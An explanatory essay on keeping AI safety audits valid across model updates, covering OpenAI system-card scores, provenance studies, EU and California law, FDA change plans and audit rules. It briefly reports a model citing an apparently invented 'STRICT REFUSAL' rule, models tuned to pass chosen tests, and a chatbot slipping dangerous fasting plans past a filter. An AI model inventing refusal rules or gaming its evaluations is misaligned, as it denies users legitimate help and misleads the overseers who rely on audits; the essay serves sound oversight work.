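Most people use the current version of a model. A hospital or government department that relies on a safety audit therefore needs to know whether the result still applies after the provider updates the model. Someone has to decide which updates require new tests and who should be told about each update.

### Three sets of safety scores for one name

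The separate scores for GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's August 2026 system card also show how quickly an audit result can go out of date:

| Test | Original | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 |

These scores are again the percentages of responses that followed OpenAI's rules on deliberately difficult prompts, so a score of 60.4 doesn't mean that ordinary users got forbidden answers 40% of the time. In the simulated conversations, an artificial user responds to the model and tries to get it to break the rules, and each of the model's replies counts towards the score. OpenAI runs these tests at the lowest reasoning setting and without the filters that protect ChatGPT users, so the scores describe the weights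 in one configuration and wouldn't change if OpenAI changed the filters.

An auditor testing the original model would have found rule violations in 16% of its replies about self-harm. After the June update the rate was 3%, so the old audit would have made the model look much more dangerous than it was. On sexual content involving minors, the failure rate fell to 0.9% in May and then rose to 6.1% in June. A customer relying on an audit of the May version would have underestimated the June rate almost sevenfold.

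Some of these drops may be due to chance. The hate scores are consistent with a test of only 57 prompts, which would mean the June version failed two prompts and the earlier versions failed none. The card warns that results vary somewhat, and it doesn't say whether any difference between the May and June versions is statistically significant.

OpenAI didn't repeat every test for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the hacking tests on a near-final version and says it added no training designed to improve hacking skills afterwards. It skipped the tests of whether the model could improve AI systems, because the August version had similar capabilities to the July one. These choices are sensible, but readers now have to check whether each finding in the card comes from tests of the released model, tests of the near-final version, or a judgment carried over from July.

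### Matching an audit to the model in service

To rely on an audit, an outsider needs a chain of custody, a documented link from the exact system that the auditor tested to the exact system now answering requests. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, looked for such a link in the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. A complete chain had three parts:

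1. The safety evaluation names the exact version tested.
2. The API shows which version is answering.
3. The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or narrow its earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 providers met the full criterion. The study also included four small tests that sent prompts to several services. Behaviour varied between endpoints for DeepSeek V3, between languages on a single service, and over 30 days of repeated requests. The tests illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. They also can't identify the cause of any difference, because no public information links the running systems to particular versions.

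Abraham and Bucknall separately studied nine developers and reached a similar conclusion, with more detail on which steps in the chain fail. One person scored each company on up to 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source for every score. A second person checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

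Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it tested. Even so, some of Anthropic's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor can't tell from the card which results belong to that snapshot.

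No company lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in the safety report. The version name in a reply is only the provider's claim, though hardware attestation could make it possible to check. *The Name Is Not the Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which two routes to a model reported the same version but behaved differently. On one route, about a tenth of the refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden part of the serving stack may have added it.

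Better disclosure is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available, and that Together AI publishes the numerical precision of its models. A hash lets an auditor record exactly which deployment an audit covered, though customers still have to trust Replicate to run that deployment.

Neither study shows that providers lack the records. A company may know exactly which weights, prompt and filters it tested and share this only with regulators. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Outsiders therefore depend on what the law makes companies record and disclose.

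### One model for its whole life under EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

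An update doesn't normally restart this process. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and it legally remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant would therefore count as one model if they came from the same pre-training run, and so would two snapshots with different names. If a provider moved an alias to a newly pre-trained model, the same name would cover two legally distinct models.

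This broad definition helps safety because a provider can't escape its duties by calling an update a new product or by claiming that its old assessment covered only the launch version. The provider has to keep its documentation current and continue assessing risks for as long as the model is in use. But the definition sets no threshold for how large an update must be before the provider has to repeat a full assessment.

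The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

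The Commission acknowledges that very few modifications are that large. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that fine-tuning with far less computing power has quickly changed what models can do. The objection is sound, since the amount of training is a poor measure of its effect. But the threshold is only an indication, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a regulator could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant.

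### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets a general duty to keep assessing a model but doesn't specify what companies must do on the day they update it. A code of practice adds some detail. Companies can sign it or show compliance in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

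The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two levels of testing. Companies that sign the code run the lighter tests, which may be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training, a wider release or access to a new tool. Each company chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

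A provider must do a full risk assessment before it first releases a model. Under the code's Measure 7.6, it must also do one when it has reason to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the code as requiring the full process before any significant update. The provider doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. OpenAI took roughly this approach to the tests it skipped in August.

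Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories update their documentation when they release a new version of a model, and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model first went on the market. The AI Office can request this documentation. Companies that build products on the model can request the parts meant for them, and should normally get any additional information they need within 14 days. The code encourages publication but doesn't require it, so the AI Office may be able to trace a model's changes when university researchers can't.

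### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, puts more weight on telling the public. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

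The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. This lets the test adapt to new techniques, but it also lets companies set the threshold. A developer could reasonably decide that an update like the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant doesn't require a new report, because the update changed how often the model broke content rules and probably didn't affect the risk of a catastrophe.

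### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device, including medical software. For smaller changes, the manufacturer records why no new review was necessary. This process suits a device that changes every few years but is slow for software that improves with new data.

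Congress authorised predetermined change control plans for medical devices in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan. It keeps records and updates the labelling so that users know what has changed.

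Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 92% of fractures on a fixed test set, and at least 88% at each participating hospital. The company couldn't release a version under the plan if it found 94% overall but only 85% at one hospital. The company would need a new review to extend the software to ankles, because the plan covers only wrists.

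The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, contain a similar idea. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. But when a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

Writing such a plan for a whole general-purpose model would be hard. A wrist scanner does one task with a clear measure of success, but nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a chatbot to do. A plan for one part of the serving stack, such as a filter, is much more realistic.

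| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the company has to do | Who finds out | Minor updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Crossing the training threshold, then a continuous duty | Notify within two weeks, keep assessing risks and updating records | The Commission | No separate notice |
| EU code of practice | The company's own trigger points, or a change that undermines its safety case | Lighter tests or a full assessment | The AI Office; other companies on request | Lighter tests at most, but relevant records need updating |
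| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a report by the time of release | The public | Exempt, by a test the developer sets |
| FDA, without a plan | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Get a new review before release | The FDA | The company records its reasons |
| FDA, with a plan | A change that the plan covers | Pass the agreed tests and keep records | The FDA in advance, then users | Covered if the plan includes them |

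None of the three rules for general-purpose models requires providers to announce every change publicly. A provider could edit a system prompt or adjust a filter without telling its customers and still comply with all three.

### Four rules for an audit

An auditor, or a customer who pays for an audit, can set stricter terms in a contract. The simplest is to **freeze the version**, so that the audit covers a fixed system and any change requires a new audit. This makes it clearest what the audit applies to and lets other people repeat the tests. It makes most sense where an unexpected change would do more harm than a delay, as in software that doses medicine. Anthropic's promise not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID comes fairly close to a freeze, though it doesn't cover the filters and routing.

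Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If someone discovers that it gives dangerous advice, it will keep giving that advice while a new audit is pending. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a way to avoid some of the delay by keeping every version of a security filter fixed and running several versions side by side. Engineers can then release an urgent fix immediately without changing the version that existing customers use, but customers who stay on the old version are still exposed. Freezing also can't prevent hardware faults or compiler bugs like those that affected Claude in 2025.

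Another possibility is to let the provider change the system but require it to report every change. Abraham and Bucknall propose something close to this for system prompts, filters, routing, tools, reasoning budgets and other parts of the serving stack, with a fixed deadline for logging each change. Nobody has to judge in advance whether a change matters. The provider can fix a fault first and report the change afterwards, and customers can rerun the tests they care about.

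A complete log of changes might be too long for anyone to read, since large providers constantly adjust their infrastructure. Detailed entries can also help attackers, who could read about a newly blocked way of asking for bomb instructions and try it on services without the fix. Most importantly, a provider can report only the changes it knows about.

To avoid full audits of trivial changes, an auditor can **retest above a threshold**. The provider runs a short test after each update and orders a full audit only if the results have moved too far. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for systems that choose between outcomes such as answering, refusing and passing the request to a person:

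D = share of test requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes.

A value above zero shows which requests someone should inspect. It isn't a failure in itself, since the new outcomes may be better. *RADE* recommends using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. The measure doesn't detect when a bad answer replaces a good one, because both count as answering, so someone also has to score the content.

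OpenAI has developed a test that a provider could repeat for each update. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. Reviewers can then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often they would occur. The requests are much closer to everyday use than those in a standard exam.

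If an auditor compares each version only with the previous one, a gradual decline can go unnoticed because no single update crosses the threshold for an audit. For example, if the threshold is a 3-point fall and ten updates each lower a safety score by 1 point, the score falls by 10 points without triggering an audit. The auditor can solve this by comparing every version with the one originally tested. Short tests are also poor at detecting rare harms. If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad answers in a million similar conversations.

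Abraham and Bucknall warn that, under their own proposed thresholds, companies may also learn to do well on the chosen tests while the model gets worse in areas the tests don't cover. They suggest changing the tests regularly and letting trusted outsiders use secret ones.

Whatever the threshold, auditors have to test the new version. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that no test of a model's answers before an update can guarantee that it will behave safely afterwards, because two models can answer alike now and respond very differently to the same further training. They conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the way the provider updates them, or the behaviour of the updated model.

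Finally, an auditor can **monitor continuously**. Only this rule of the four can catch a change the provider hasn't noticed, and it would become essential if models learned during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that today's updates happen in separate steps, with training before release. A model that learned from every conversation would have no fixed version to freeze and no obvious moment for a retest.

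But monitoring finds problems only after users have encountered them, and cheap monitors detect changes without showing whether they matter. Whoever runs the monitoring also needs permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking from providers' contract terms. They cite a case from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause about competing products. Benchmarking was reportedly among the reasons.

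### A small safety update under each rule

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help people starve themselves, but gives dangerous fasting plans to users who say they are training for a sport. The provider writes a stricter filter to block these plans. It tests the old and new filters on the same 2,000 saved answers, so that random variation in the model's answers doesn't affect the comparison. The new filter blocks 34 answers that the old one let through, of which 26 are dangerous plans and 8 are harmless answers about sports nutrition.

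If the contract freezes the version and a new audit takes two weeks, the old filter stays in place until the audit ends. At ten people a day, 140 people would receive a dangerous plan in that time. This is the providers' best argument against strict freezing, and it is hard to answer.

If the provider only has to give notice, it can switch on the new filter at once and log the time, the old and new filter versions and the general subject. It can withhold the exact wording that got past the old filter until the fix is running everywhere. Companies that serve athletes would then know to check their own products.

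D is 34/2,000, or 1.7%, so a contract that requires a full audit only above a 2% threshold wouldn't require one for this update. But if only 40 of the saved answers are harmless ones about sports nutrition, the filter now blocks a fifth of them. The overall figure doesn't show this, so the threshold should apply separately to each group of requests that the update is likely to affect.

The cheapest monitors probably wouldn't detect the update. Log-probability tracking sends the letter "x", which is unrelated to fasting and so wouldn't activate the filter. A monitor would need prompts about food and sport, and its operator would have to think to include them.

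This update would probably not require a new report under SB 53 or a full assessment under the EU code, since it hardly affects the risks those rules mainly cover. If the chatbot were a medical device, the FDA's requirements would depend on whether the manufacturer's plan covered new filters. If it did, the company could release the fix as soon as it passed the agreed tests.

An audit contract could borrow that arrangement. The auditor and the provider would agree in advance on which urgent fixes the provider may make, such as stricter filters, and on a short test with a limit for each affected group. The provider could switch on the fasting filter the same day, log the change, and finish the test within a few days, always comparing the result with the version the auditor examined. In this case, the test would show that the filter blocks too many harmless answers, and the provider would have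 to correct it. Until then, the audit report could include a dated note that its results apply to the old filter and that the new one blocks a fifth of harmless answers about sports nutrition.
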